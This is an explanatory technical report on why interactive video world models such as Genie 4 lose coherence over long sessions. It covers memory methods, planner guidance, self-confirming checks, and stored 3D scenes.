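Anchors alone don't stop drift. *Train Short, Inference Long* (2026) kept the first three latent frames throughout each video and still found changes in colour and structure. Zhao and colleagues' original model also had an anchor, but its output still faded to black.

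Anchors can also make it harder for a scene to change. If a user walks from a sunny garden into a dark cellar, the first frames still show sunlight and grass, so they bias the cellar towards the wrong light and colours. If the user types "it starts to snow", those frames still show a green lawn. *DySink* (2026) warns that outdated anchors can make a model less able to follow changes in the scene or its motion. In severe cases, the scene abruptly resets or the movement loops. *DySink* chooses older frames that suit the current view, and ignores a chosen frame if the attention heads converge on it too strongly.

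Google says that drift in Genie 4 becomes more noticeable after several complex text edits. Outdated anchors could cause that, but so could many other things, and DeepMind hasn't disclosed whether Genie 4 has anchors.

Stability and motion can conflict even without anchors. *Vorch-Streamer* (2026), which generates video of people, compared training on full-length sequences with training on five randomly chosen blocks from each. Full-length training cut the drift score from 0.070 to 0.029 and best preserved people's identity, but it didn't produce the most motion.

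A low drift score can be misleading. *Train Short, Inference Long* calculates drift by comparing picture quality in the first and last two seconds of a video, so a frozen picture would score perfectly. A fair test of Genie 4 would measure drift and movement together, and check that typed changes still take effect late in the session.

### A sharp picture of the wrong room

These remedies help the model produce a realistic next frame from its context, but they can't restore information that the context has lost. In the earlier cottage example, the red armchair became a blue sofa. Every frame of the new room could still have been sharp and bright, with natural colours, so a test of picture quality would not have detected the change.

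Training for realism can even miss this kind of failure. *LongForcing* includes a proof that a model can match every short stretch of video perfectly and still get the long video wrong. For example, suppose half of all cottages have green doors and half have red ones. One model always keeps the door's colour, while another always switches it when the door is out of view, and the door stays out of view for longer than the stretches used in training. Each stretch then shows the door in one colour at most, and the two colours appear equally often, so both models do equally well in training.

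Zhao and colleagues found a related problem when they trained only for overall similarity to real frames. Every run moved towards the average appearance of the training footage, whatever scene it started from, so their final method also rewards faithfulness to the original scene.

*WorldRoamBench* shows the failure in interactive models. Even when the commands retraced a path exactly, models generated a different scene on the way back.

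*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore measures accumulated errors and faulty memory separately, and notes that they often make each other worse. If the living room had turned yellow before the user left, even a model with a perfect memory would show the same armchair in the wrong colour when the user returned.

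## How much of the past can a real-time model remember?

A real-time model can usually keep only a few seconds of video in full detail, because every stored frame takes up memory and slows down each new frame. To remember more, it has to compress the older frames, look up the ones it needs, or summarise them. The best 2026 systems can bring back a static view after about a minute. They are much worse with people who move or things that change while out of view.

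### How a new frame draws on old ones

The model uses attention to draw on past frames when it generates a new one. It divides each latent frame into tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture, and computes three lists of numbers for every token. The query represents the information relevant to a new patch, the key represents the kind of information a past patch contains, and the value holds that information.

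Suppose the user walks back into the cottage's living room, and the model is generating the patch where the red armchair stood. It compares the patch's query q with the key kᵢ of every past token, which gives a score sᵢ for each. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values vᵢ in those proportions:

sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

result = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

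Here d is the number of entries in the query. If three past tokens show the armchair, a wall and the lawn, and they score 4, 1 and 0, the armchair gets about 94% of the weight. If the armchair drops out of the context, the other two weights still add up to 1, so the wall gets 73% and the lawn 27%. Attention returns a mixture either way, which is one reason a model can keep generating smoothly after a room has dropped out of its context.

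The keys and values of a finished frame don't change, so the model stores them in a cache instead of recomputing them for every new frame. The model compares each new token with every token in the cache, so doubling the history doubles both the number of comparisons per frame and the amount of stored data.

### What two minutes would take

The following example uses round assumptions, not Genie 4's settings, which DeepMind has not disclosed. A 720p picture has 3,600 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so each latent frame has 3,600 tokens. Each latent frame covers four video frames, which makes six latent frames per second. (These tokens have nothing to do with the 240 per frame in Google's prices.) The network has 40 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value of 5,120 numbers, at two bytes per number:

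2 × 40 × 5,120 × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes per token

| History kept | Tokens in the cache | Comparisons per new latent frame, in each layer | Size of the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 21,600 | 78 million | 18 gigabytes |
| 8 seconds | 172,800 | 622 million | 142 gigabytes |
| 1 minute | 1.3 million | 4.7 billion | 1.1 terabytes |
| 2 minutes | 2.6 million | 9.3 billion | 2.1 terabytes |

The second minute of a session would also require three times as much attention computation as the first, because the cache would hold 90 seconds of history on average instead of 30. Storing one-byte numbers would halve the cache's size, but it would still grow with every frame.

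*ReWorld* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive model built on a fairly small video generator with about 5 billion parameters. With a full cache, the model could complete 32-second runs at 720p, but it ran out of memory in the next longest test, at 48 seconds.

*Geometry-Aware Implicit Memory for Video World Models* (2026) describes the general solution as replacing the full history with a memory state m, so that the model generates from

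p(next frames | m, actions)

The methods below differ in how they turn the history into m.

### Keeping only the latest frames

The simplest method is a sliding window, in which the oldest latent frame leaves the cache whenever a new one enters. Compute per frame stays constant however long the session runs, and the model keeps the recent past in full detail. But it loses everything older, as with the red armchair in the cottage.

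### Compressing older frames

A model can also merge neighbouring tokens in older frames. Merging each 4 by 4 block into one token would shrink two minutes of history from 2.6 million tokens to 162,000, and the example cache from 2.1 terabytes to 133 gigabytes. Each token would then cover 64 by 64 pixels. That would probably keep enough detail to preserve the armchair, but might lose the pattern on its cushion or a face across a railway platform.

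Compressing everything by the same factor only postpones the problem, since the cache keeps growing. A model could instead halve the number of tokens for each second further back. The total would then never exceed 43,200 tokens, twice what the latest second needs. But the second of video 10 seconds back would get only 21 tokens, and the one 15 seconds back would get less than one.

Experiments have given mixed results on how well compression works. When Chen and colleagues averaged older frames, their example videos drifted or showed a newly invented scene when the view returned to an earlier place. *Compression and Retrieval* (2026) reports that learned compression outperformed both retrieval and models that kept all recent frames, in tests of extending videos and revisiting scenes. Its model places the compressed tokens beside those of the new video and uses attention to select what is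 relevant. It also works when the view suddenly jumps, which is a good test of long-term memory because the model can't just continue from the previous frame.

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that plain averaging discards detail indiscriminately, while a trained compressor can learn which details the model will need later.

### Looking up frames by camera position

Most of the time, almost all of the past is irrelevant. A user who returns to the living room doesn't need the frames of the garden. Retrieval methods therefore store many past frames but bring back only a few:

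1. Store each past latent frame with the camera's position and direction. *WorldCam* (2026), a model of game worlds, calculates these by adding up the movements that the user's actions command.
2. When the camera moves, search for stored frames with a similar position or an overlapping view.
3. Put those frames back into the context, beside the most recent ones.
4. Let attention draw on both.

A system needs much less memory if it stores latent frames instead of their keys and values. Suppose each block of 8 by 8 pixels becomes 16 two-byte numbers and each token covers four blocks, or 128 bytes. Two minutes would then fit into about 330 megabytes, 6,400 times less than the full key-value cache. The model would have to compute and hold keys and values only for the frames it brings back.

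ReWorld uses a version of this method with strict limits. Its working cache holds 12 chunks of four latent frames each, or eight seconds of video in total. These are the first chunk of the session, the five most recent, and six "landmarks" from earlier. A separate bank in ordinary computer memory holds up to 30 landmarks, or 20 seconds of video.

The system saves a new landmark to this bank only after the camera has travelled a certain distance since the last one, so standing still doesn't fill the bank with copies. When the bank is full, the system deletes the landmark whose camera position is closest to another's, but never the first two.

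Saving a place that is already in the bank may still be useful. When Chen and colleagues simulated a rule against doing so, the bank covered only about 64% of later revisits after a long gap.

ReWorld tests its model's memory by sending the camera out and back along the same path and comparing early frames with the matching frames on return. The table gives the DINO similarity, a score from an image-recognition network that reflects whether two frames have the same layout (1 means identical). The movement column shows how far the picture moved on the outward half of the 16-second trip.

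| Model | What it can draw on | Movement, in pixels | Similarity, 8-second trip | Similarity, 16-second trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | Recent frames and frames chosen by place | 210 | 0.969 | 0.942 |
| ReWorld | Recent frames and landmarks | 615 | 0.913 | 0.932 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Recent frames and frames chosen by view | 724 | 0.891 | 0.850 |
| SANA-WM | Running summary | 499 | 0.810 | 0.700 |
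| Yume-1.5 | Unlimited history | 332 | 0.747 | 0.661 |
| DreamX | | 454 | 0.740 | 0.603 |
| LingBot-World | Last 52 latent frames | 834 | 0.663 | 0.509 |

The three models that retrieve frames by place or view did best at both lengths. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) describes one of them, HY-WorldPlay, as combining recent frames with older ones from nearby places. HY-WorldPlay scored highest, but it also moved the least, which makes a high score easier to get.

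LingBot-World's result shows that keeping a frame doesn't guarantee that the model will reproduce it. On the eight-second trip, the starting view was still in the model's window, but the similarity score was only 0.663. The model may have made poor use of the frame, or its camera may have missed the starting point on the way back.

Chen and colleagues also ran trips of up to 64 seconds and report that ReWorld still regenerated the starting view, which is impressive for a model with only eight seconds of video in its working cache. However, the test uses views from the first fifth of the trip, and ReWorld never deletes its first chunk or its first two landmarks. A room that the user enters halfway through a session would be a harder test, because ReWorld could delete the chunks and landmarks that record it.

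#### When retrieval brings back the wrong frames

Retrieval depends on accurate steering. If the user commands a 90-degree turn but the generated picture turns only 80 degrees, the system records the wrong direction and may later fetch the wrong frames. Searching by position alone can also fail, because the nearest stored camera might be on the other side of a wall or facing the other way. WorldCam therefore narrows its search in stages. *WorldCrafter* (2026) chooses the set of frames that best covers the current view, then condenses them into a fixed number of tokens.

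A model also has to learn to use what it retrieves, but most footage contains few useful examples because people rarely film a place, leave and come back. Chen and colleagues played some of their training clips forwards and then backwards to create artificial returns. For the same reason, *Compression and Retrieval* uses scenes built in a game engine.

Training a model to follow commands can even weaken its memory. When Chen and colleagues fed the user's commands directly into the network, control improved, but the model got worse at recreating places the user returned to. A model can follow a command using only the last few frames, so this training does little to teach it to use earlier ones. They solved this by splitting the network's 24 attention heads during training. Eighteen heads could use only the last two seconds and six could use the whole history, with the roles reassigned at every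 training step so that every head was trained on both tasks.

### Keeping a running summary

The remaining method stores no old frames at all. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World-T3*, a study led by Meta, gave a video model a fixed-size grid of numbers, W, in each layer and updated it throughout the session:

1. When a group of frames leaves the recent window of about five seconds, the system converts the camera's view into a list of numbers φ, and the content of the frames into another list v.
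2. It calculates Wφ, which is what the memory currently returns for that view.
3. It adjusts W to bring Wφ closer to v.
4. When the camera reaches a new view, the system calculates Wφ for that view and adds the result to the frame it is generating.

After every update, W is the grid that minimises

Σ wᵢ|vᵢ − Wφᵢ|² + μ|W − W₀|²

The sum runs over all views so far, and wᵢ is the importance of each. W₀ is the starting grid from training, and the small constant μ keeps W from moving too far from it. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because a slow pan produces dozens of nearly identical views. A simpler rule would write the same content repeatedly and degrade older memories, while theirs mainly adds what is new.

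Memory use and work per frame therefore stay constant however long the session runs. But a grid of fixed size can't hold unlimited detail. It can exactly reproduce at most as many independent views as there are numbers in φ. Beyond that limit, making some views more accurate makes others less accurate.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on 120 ten-second clips in which the camera went out for five seconds and retraced its path. They compared frames up to nine seconds apart, all further apart than the recent window could cover. Every model ran on a single Nvidia B200, a data-centre processor:

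| Model | Frames per second | Peak memory | Similarity on return | Match with real footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-T3 | 20.6 | 54 GB | 0.961 | 18.3 dB |
| SANA-WM | 14.2 | 48 GB | 0.920 | 13.5 dB |
| DreamX-AR | 11.0 | 76 GB | 0.877 | 11.7 dB |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 7.1 | 76 GB | 0.823 | 11.2 dB |
| HY-World 1.5 | 4.5 | 110 GB | 0.856 | 10.8 dB |
| LingBot-Fast | 1.6 | 144 GB | 0.858 | 10.6 dB |

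World-T3's lead over SANA-WM in the last column means its average squared pixel error was about a third of SANA-WM's. It was also the only model to exceed the playback rate of 16 frames per second, though it would still be too slow for Genie 4's rate of 24.

The speed comes partly from cutting denoising passes from 50 to 4. The 50-pass version ran at only 4.4 frames per second. The faster version scored slightly lower for visual quality (74.5 against 75.2 out of 100) but higher on revisits, so speed and memory don't always conflict.

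World-T3's lead warrants caution because its developers used clips from their own data and optimised their model for this processor, but ran the others with the published code. A nine-second gap is also too short to show how much the summary retains after a minute, when it has to cover many more views.

The results also conflict with Chen's. HY-World 1.5, which Chen and colleagues call HY-WorldPlay, had the best similarity score in their test but the second worst in Wu's. Steering errors probably explain much of the difference, because HY-World 1.5 had the largest rotation error in Wu's test, at 12.9 degrees compared with 1.1 for World-T3. The two groups may also have used different versions of the model.

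| Method | What the model keeps | What it loses | Cost as the session grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The last few seconds in full | Everything older | Constant |
| Compression | A coarse version of the whole past | Fine detail | Slow growth, or constant if older frames shrink further |
| Retrieval | Selected old frames in full | Frames it deletes or fails to find | Constant per frame; storage grows unless capped |
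| Running summary | A blend of all past views | Detail, as more views compete for space | Constant |

### Frozen people and out-of-date rooms

Retrieval by camera position works well for static places because a room looks the same from the same spot whenever the user returns, but people move. Suppose the woman in the green coat is walking along the platform at 1.4 metres per second when the user turns away. After 20 seconds she should be 28 metres further on. The stored frame that best matches the user's view still shows her where she was, so a model that copies it faithfully puts her back there, and better retrieval would make this mistake more likely.

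*Out of Sight but Not Out of Mind* (2026) reports that in existing models, moving subjects that leave the view often come back frozen or distorted, or don't come back at all. *LiveWorld* (2026) attributes this to models updating only what the camera can see, so everything else stays as it was when last in view.

*World Observer* (2026) measures the problem by locating each object in 3D before it leaves the view and after it returns. One score measures how often objects leave and return when they should. Another compares how far they moved while out of view with how far they should have moved. This comparison can detect that a commuter froze while out of view, which a test of appearance alone would miss.

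One remedy is to remember how an object looks but not where it was. *WorldCraft* (2026), a model in which users can move objects, keeps moving an object along its path while the object is out of view. It filters out the old frames that would pull the object back to its previous position and uses the rest for the object's appearance and the surrounding scene. This requires a path for each object, which a user might specify for a mug but probably not for 50 commuters.

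Changes to the place itself cause a related problem. If a user paints a white wall blue, the memory holds frames of the same wall in both colours, and the camera's position doesn't distinguish them. A running summary like World-T3's could blend them. Its final state doesn't depend on the order of the views, so if both frames had equal importance, the memory would return something halfway between white and blue.

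Deleting all the older frames would remove the white wall, but also the ceiling and furniture, which haven't changed. *Old Is Not False* (2026) therefore examines when stored frames are still valid after an action. In one experiment, a correct picture of the changed place from the right viewpoint helped the model far more when its timestamp was after the change than before it. In a live session, though, no such picture exists until the model generates it.

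### What DeepMind has disclosed about memory and cost

DeepMind's engineers have described the trade-off in Genie 4 only in general terms. 虎嗅网 reports that Hang Qi, a research engineer at DeepMind, said the team had to adjust the model's configuration repeatedly and optimise its components to balance quality, speed and computing resources. Qi also said a single model predicts sound and video together, so the two presumably have to share the same computing resources.

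DeepMind called Genie 3's ability to keep a world consistent for minutes "emergent", according to the AI news site Data Phoenix. This means the ability arose from training, without engineers specifying what the model should remember. It doesn't explain how Genie 3 stores the past. In the worked example, a full cache for its one-minute memory would take about 1.1 terabytes, so Genie 3 may have a smaller network, store the past more compactly, or spread the work across many processors.

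Google charges developers the same price for the second minute of a Genie 4 session as for the first, even though the second would take three times as much attention computation if the model kept a full cache. This is weak evidence that Genie 4 uses the rolling window that Google's documentation reportedly describes, in which computation per frame stays constant. But Google could also be charging an average.

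## Does Gemini's guidance keep a scene coherent?

Gemini's guidance probably helps Genie 4 show events in a sensible order, but it can do much less to preserve a room's layout or a person's face. Nobody appears to have compared Genie 4 with and without guidance, so Gemini's contribution to the two-minute figure is unknown.

### How the models divide the work

According to Google DeepMind, Gemini Omni anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, Genie 4 generates the scene, and other Gemini models do the reasoning. During a live session, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a relatively cheap model, does most of that reasoning as the guiding agent.

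According to DeepMind's launch post, which Deutscher quotes, Gemini breaks a goal into steps and reviews incoming frames to "verify that each step succeeded". If the user intervenes, it changes the plan. 智东西 adds that Gemini uses the surrounding scene to interpret typed instructions, and keeps steering when the user types nothing. In one clip, the user's prompts produce a shooting star and lead a crane towards a piano in the snow.

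Deutscher also writes that Flash makes the frames consistent with one another. This claim goes further than the passage she quotes, which is about goals and steps. DeepMind's public page says only that Gemini's reasoning helps maintain coherence and continuity.

### A kitchen fire, step by step

虎嗅网 illustrates the purpose of guidance with a kitchen fire. If a stove catches fire, smoke should appear, the sprinklers should start, and people should react. The loop could handle this as follows. (The instructions are invented, because DeepMind hasn't published the messages that Gemini sends.)

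1. The user types "the stove catches fire". Gemini checks the recent frames, which show two cooks in a restaurant kitchen, and plans four steps: flames, smoke, sprinklers, and cooks hurrying out.
2. Gemini sends the first instruction, "flames rise from the pan on the left". Genie 4 generates the next frames from this text and the rest of its context.
3. Gemini reviews those frames. If there are no flames, it rewords the instruction and tries again. If there are, it moves on to the smoke.
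4. Before the sprinklers start, the user types "a cook puts a lid on the pan". Gemini drops the sprinklers from the plan and has the flames die down instead.

Genie 4 could probably generate the smoke without Gemini, since smoke closely follows flames in most footage. The sprinklers are harder because they may respond to a fire that started many seconds earlier. The frames showing its start may no longer be in Genie 4's context, but Gemini's plan can still include the fire.

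Checking each step can make a session much more likely to show all of them. Suppose a session has four steps, and Genie 4 shows each one 80% of the time when instructed. All four then appear in 41% of sessions (0.8⁴). If Gemini spots every failure and repeats the instruction once, each step's chance rises to 96% (1 − 0.2²), and all four appear in 85% of sessions. If Gemini misses half of the failures, that figure falls to 60%.

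Models sometimes fail to start an event, as HY-WorldPlay often did in Zhou and colleagues' tests. A planner that detected the failure could at least try again.

### Why text is better at events than at appearance

The caption "the sprinklers turn on" contains most of the information Genie 4 needs to generate the event, but "a red armchair stands by the fireplace" fits thousands of different armchairs. A 50-word caption takes up about 300 bytes, while a latent frame in the earlier storage example takes up about 460,000, or roughly 1,500 times as much. Much of the frame's extra detail doesn't matter to the user, but some of it makes the armchair recognisable as the same one.

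Gemini could still help with anything a sentence can describe. If it recorded the red armchair before the user left the cottage's living room, it could include the armchair in its guidance when the user came back, which might keep Genie 4 from replacing it with the blue sofa. The new armchair would be red but might have different legs or stand on the wrong side of the fireplace. Similarly, a note about the woman behind the pillar could preserve her green coat but not her face. DeepMind hasn't disclosed whether Gemini keeps such notes.

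Notes can also conflict with the picture. In an example from 雷峰网, an event log lists a door as closed, but Genie 4 later shows it open. Someone may have opened it in between, the log may be out of date, or the picture may have drifted. The system has to work out which happened before it can correct anything.

Gemini's guidance might cause some drift, because its instructions reach Genie 4 as text, and drift becomes more noticeable after several complex text edits. But Deutscher reports that using more prompts, and more precise ones, improves the quality of robot simulations. Both could be true if detailed prompts improve each step but every change risks shifting the scene. DeepMind has published no measurements of either effect.

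### The checkers experiment

In DeepMind's robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon plans the steps and sends them to Genie 4 as text captions. The task is to simulate Apollo, Apptronik's humanoid robot, playing checkers. Deutscher suggests that a brief request for footage of a robot arm soldering two car parts could become dozens of captions, each several sentences long.

雷峰网 calls these "interleaved text captions", because text and generated video alternate. With five-second steps at 24 frames per second, the sequence would look like this:

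caption 1 → frames 1–120 → caption 2 → frames 121–240 → …

For one move, Argon might use captions to tell the robot to reach for a piece, grip it, lift it, carry it to another square and let go. Argon doesn't have to write the captions for the whole game in advance, so later ones can depend on how the game has gone.

Each caption has to change one part of the scene and leave the rest unchanged. Once the robot is holding a piece, the next caption should move only the arm and that piece. The grip has to continue from the previous step, and the other pieces (23 at the start of a standard game) have to stay on their squares.

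DeepMind showed a video of the result but doesn't appear to have published any measurements. It hasn't reported how many games it simulated, what share of the moves were legal, how often Genie 4 failed to follow a caption, or how well Genie 4 did without Argon. DeepMind also doesn't say on its public page whether Argon checks the frames after each step, as Flash does in ordinary sessions.

The video is evidence that a planner can lead Genie 4 through several connected actions, at least in a selected example. It is weak evidence about longer tasks. If each move takes about 10 seconds, a 120-second session fits only 12 moves, and most checkers games are much longer.

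### When an instruction to succeed produces success

The main risk of this arrangement is self-confirmation, in which Gemini specifies what should happen, Genie 4 generates a picture of it, and Gemini uses the picture as proof. 雷峰网 compares this to a match in which both the player and the referee are AI.

Take the simulated robot arm with a pipette, and suppose that it misses its well:

1. Gemini sends the caption "the arm dispenses the liquid into the well".
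2. The tip of the pipette is a centimetre to one side. In a real laboratory, the liquid would land outside the well.
3. Genie 4 generates frames that fit both the earlier picture and the caption. It may show the liquid in the well anyway, perhaps by shifting the tip slightly or bending the stream.
4. Gemini sees liquid in the well and marks the step as complete.
5. An AI agent that is practising in this world gets credit for a miss.

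A hypothetical example illustrates how much this weakens Gemini's check. Suppose the arm aims correctly half of the time, and Genie 4 shows success in 95% of those cases. If Genie 4 also shows success in 10% of misses, there is a 90% chance that the aim was good when the frames show success (0.95 / 1.05). If the caption raises the share of misses shown as successes to 90%, that chance falls to 51% (0.95 / 1.85). Gemini would then learn almost nothing about the aim from the frames, even if it read them perfectly.

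This hardly matters for a film scene, because a director who asks for a full well wants to see one. Robot training needs examples of failure as well as success. The Decoder reported that when DeepMind tested its SIMA agent in Genie 3's worlds, the simulation wasn't given the agent's goals and responded only to its actions. Genie 4's captions can reveal those goals. Captions that leave out the result, such as "the arm lowers and releases the liquid", would reduce the problem.

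Looking more closely might not help either. 雷峰网 suggests that a planner could label each step as in progress, complete, failed or unconfirmed, and gather more evidence before accepting an unconfirmed one. Checking again works in a real laboratory because the well is either full or empty before anyone looks. In Genie 4, a well hidden by the pipette may be neither, because the model generates its contents when it comes into view, and the caption can influence what appears.

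### Independent checks

The easiest remedy for the game of checkers is a separate program that reads the position of every piece before and after a move and compares the change with the rules. Suppose Argon's instruction is to move a piece one square, and Genie 4 does this, but a piece on the far side of the board vanishes. A planner that checks only for the requested move would accept the result. The rules program would reject it, because a piece can leave the board only when an opponent jumps over it.

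Checking the pipette scene requires a physics engine, or at least some geometry, to calculate from the tip's position where the liquid should land and compare that with the picture. Before Genie 4 came out, Google said that Genie works without a game engine in the background, so developers would have to add an engine and supply it with positions.

If those positions come from the generated frames, the check can fail in the same way as Gemini's. Genie 4 may have moved the tip over the well to match the caption, and the engine would then correctly calculate a hit. Using the arm's commanded position would avoid this, since Genie 4 can't alter the command. But in the experiments DeepMind describes, Genie 4 receives the steps as text, so there may be no precise command to use.

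The counterfactual pipette test could show how often Genie 4 turns misses into successes, but a planner in a live session still would not know whether a particular success was genuine.

### A slow planner and a fast generator

Genie 4 keeps generating while Gemini examines the frames, reasons about them and writes an instruction. If this takes one second, Genie 4 receives an instruction based on a view that is already 24 frames old.

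DeepMind hasn't published Gemini's delay. Typed changes take one to two seconds to appear, so if Gemini interprets them first, as 智东西's account suggests, that step must take less than two seconds. Reviewing a stretch of video could take more or less time than interpreting a sentence.

| Planner's delay | Age of the view | Distance covered by a person walking at 1.4 m/s | Distance covered by a motorcycle at 50 km/h |
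|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 12 frames | 0.7 m | 7 m |
| 1 second | 24 frames | 1.4 m | 14 m |
| 2 seconds | 48 frames | 2.8 m | 28 m |

雷峰网 describes a motorcycle approaching a red light. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h, is 25 metres from the line when Gemini detects it, and needs about 14 metres to stop. Gemini's instruction to brake is correct, but it arrives one second later, when only 11 metres are left, so the motorcycle stops about 3 metres past the line.

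雷峰网 suggests running the two models at different speeds. Genie 4 would generate frames continuously, and Gemini would send new instructions only at important moments. If Genie 4 waited for Gemini before generating more frames, the world would freeze during each wait. Each instruction could include the time of the view it was based on and a condition, such as "brake only if the motorcycle is more than 15 metres from the line". The system would discard instructions that no longer applied.

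Also, some actions can be interrupted safely only at certain points. If the robot is holding a checkers piece when it gets an instruction to pick up another, it first has to put that piece down. DeepMind hasn't disclosed how Genie 4 schedules such changes.

A delay of a second or two matters little for the kitchen fire, where smoke can take several seconds to gather. But a ball dropped from 2 metres would land before a planner with a one-second delay could react, so Genie 4 has to get fast physics right without the planner's help.

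### What a comparison would need to show

Indirect evidence suggests that a scene can stay coherent for two minutes without Gemini's guidance. Parker-Holder and Fruchter claimed more than two minutes of consistency for Genie 3, and 智东西 lists Gemini's multi-step reasoning and scene control among Genie 4's new features. Guidance may still improve those two minutes.

Gemini's guidance evidently doesn't prevent drift, which Google still lists among Genie 4's limitations. A planner should also be able to detect an error like the one with the motorcyclist's helmet in the launch footage, although DeepMind hasn't said whether Gemini was guiding that session.

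Research on other video models suggests that a second model can improve results, but under easier conditions than a live session. In Yuan and colleagues' physics tests, the second model could reject a bad candidate video before anyone saw it. In a live session, the user has probably seen the bad frames by the time Gemini reviews them, so Gemini can only try to correct the frames that follow.

A fair comparison would start from the same prompts and use three versions of Genie 4:

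- Genie 4 alone, with only the user's instructions.
- Genie 4 with a plan that Gemini writes at the start and sends at fixed times, without looking at the frames.
- Genie 4 with the full loop, in which Gemini checks each step and revises the plan.

Comparing the first two versions would show how much the more detailed text helps, and comparing the last two would show how much watching the scene helps. Judges who haven't seen Gemini's plan would need to score the order of events separately from how objects look after a revisit. Running 30 two-minute sessions of each version would cost about $1,100 at Google's developer prices, but outsiders could run the test only if Google let them turn off Gemini's guidance.

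Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects more "hybrid world models" in which Gemini writes both code and text for Genie, according to TechCrunch. Code could specify some things, such as the square each checkers piece occupies, far more exactly than a caption can.

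## Do models that store the scene separately stay coherent longer?

Storing a scene separately helps a model bring back walls, furniture and streets, because a stored wall doesn't change while the user is elsewhere. It helps much less with fire, crowds or anything the camera can't see. In an October 2026 comparison of nine systems, the best system with a stored 3D scene beat both models that worked only from earlier frames, but several others with stored scenes did not.

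An explicit scene state is a record of geometry, objects or events that a system stores separately from the generated frames. Genie 4 doesn't seem to have one for geometry.

### A locked door, ten minutes later

Suppose a user locks the cottage's front door, walks to the village and comes back ten minutes later to try the handle. Genie 4 couldn't attempt this because its sessions stop at two minutes, but the task shows how three designs differ. The door's colour and position are visible, but a locked door looks just like an unlocked one.

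| Design | What preserves the door's appearance | What preserves the lock | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-by-frame model | Old frames of the door | The frames in which the key turned | The system drops those frames or doesn't find them |
| Stored 3D geometry | A saved shape with colours | Nothing | The right door is there, but it opens |
| Game engine | A saved 3D object | A variable, locked = true | A bug resets the variable, or nobody programmed a lock |

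Ten minutes is 14,400 frames at 24 frames per second. In the earlier storage example, a full cache of them would take about 10.6 terabytes, so a frame-by-frame model would have to compress the frames or retrieve selected ones. Searching by camera position should return frames of the door, but nearly all of them look the same before and after the key turned. The system has to retrieve the one or two seconds that show the key turning, and the model then has to infer how the handle should behave. Otherwise it will probably show the door opening when someone presses the handle, because that is what usually happens in footage.

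The game engine needs only one bit for the lock, plus a rule that the door opens only if "locked" is false. Its weakness is that a programmer has to write every rule in advance. If the user has lost the key and tries a hairpin, nothing happens unless there is a rule for hairpins.

### How stored geometry works

A system can build a 3D scene from ordinary pictures in five steps:

1. Estimate the depth of every pixel, meaning how far away the surface is.
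2. Estimate where the camera was and which way it faced. In an interactive world, the user's commands give a good first estimate.
3. Use the depth to place each pixel at a point in 3D space.
4. Merge the points from many frames into one scene.
5. Draw that scene from the new camera position whenever the user moves.

For step 3, let u be a pixel's horizontal position in a picture 1,280 pixels wide, d its depth, and f the focal length in pixels, which describes the camera's zoom. The point's distance to the right of the camera's line of sight is

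X = d × (u − 640) / f

The vertical position works the same way. Step 5 reverses the calculation for the new camera, from which the point has sideways distance X′ and depth d′:

u′ = 640 + f × X′ / d′

If the door handle appears at u = 840 and is 4 metres away, and f is 1,000, then X is 0.8 metres. If the user steps 1 metre to the right without turning, X′ is −0.2 metres, and the handle should appear at pixel 590.

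An error in the depth puts the handle in the wrong place. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that can generate both pictures and depth maps. In the company's own tests on seven collections of scenes, the model's 3D points were off by 2.5% on average, compared with 2.9% for the best specialist model. If the system overestimates the handle's depth by 2.5%, or 10 centimetres, it draws the handle at pixel 596 instead of 590 when the user returns from a new angle. But if the user returns to the original viewpoint, the handle appears at pixel 840 whatever the depth error, because the errors in steps 3 and 5 cancel. Returning from a new angle is therefore the harder test for stored geometry, as it was for Genie 3.

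Loose points leave gaps when the camera moves closer, so many systems replace them with 3D Gaussians. A Gaussian is a soft, coloured blob with a position, size, orientation and opacity. To draw a pixel, the system blends the blobs behind it, starting with the nearest:

colour = α₁c₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂c₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)α₃c₃ + …

Here c is a blob's colour and α is its opacity, from 0 to 1. A half-transparent red curtain in front of a solid white wall gives half red and half white, which is pink. World Labs converts its point clouds into Gaussians like these, and the finished scene runs on the user's device.

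### Why walls last better than fire

Step 4 works only if nothing in the scene moves. Two frames of a wall, taken two seconds apart, give points in the same place, so the second frame confirms the first. But if a woman is walking at 1.4 metres per second, the system records two copies of her, 2.8 metres apart. It can keep both, blur them together or delete one, but it can't work out from any of these where she will be in ten minutes.

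Fire and water are even harder to store. A flame has no lasting surface to measure, and a reflection on a pond moves when the viewer does, so depth estimates from different frames don't match. A system could store a separate scene for each moment, but that would record only what the camera saw. The system would still have to predict how the fire burns after the user leaves.

Researchers and companies that build these systems acknowledge the problem. *WorldCrafter* notes that explicit spatial memories need accurate geometry and work poorly in dynamic scenes. Radiance Fields' *World Labs Unveils New Model, Marble* reports that Marble, World Labs' tool for making 3D worlds, suits interiors and landscapes better than people or pets. But the article reports that a finished Marble world stays intact with no time limit, which no frame-by-frame system has demonstrated.

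### Combining a stored scene with generated video

A hybrid system uses the stored scene as a guide and has a video model generate the picture that the user sees. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *L3G-World*, built one that repeats four steps:

1. Draw the stored Gaussians from the next camera positions. Each Gaussian holds latent features as well as a colour, so the result is already in the compressed form that the video model uses.
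2. Have the video model generate the next group of frames from this drawing and some earlier frames.
3. Compare the stored scene with the new frames. Add Gaussians where the scene is empty or clearly wrong, and correct the existing ones that are in view.
4. Leave everything else unchanged.

Because of step 4, spending ten minutes in the village shouldn't affect the stored cottage. The memory grows with the area explored, not with time. On one set of test scenes, it held about 33,000 Gaussians in 12 megabytes, while NeoVerse, which adds new Gaussians for every frame, needed 8.8 million and 502 megabytes.

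But step 3 could also corrupt the stored scene. If the video model generates a yellowish door when the user returns, the update may change the stored door to match. A flickering fire would probably keep triggering changes because the update would treat each flicker as an error.

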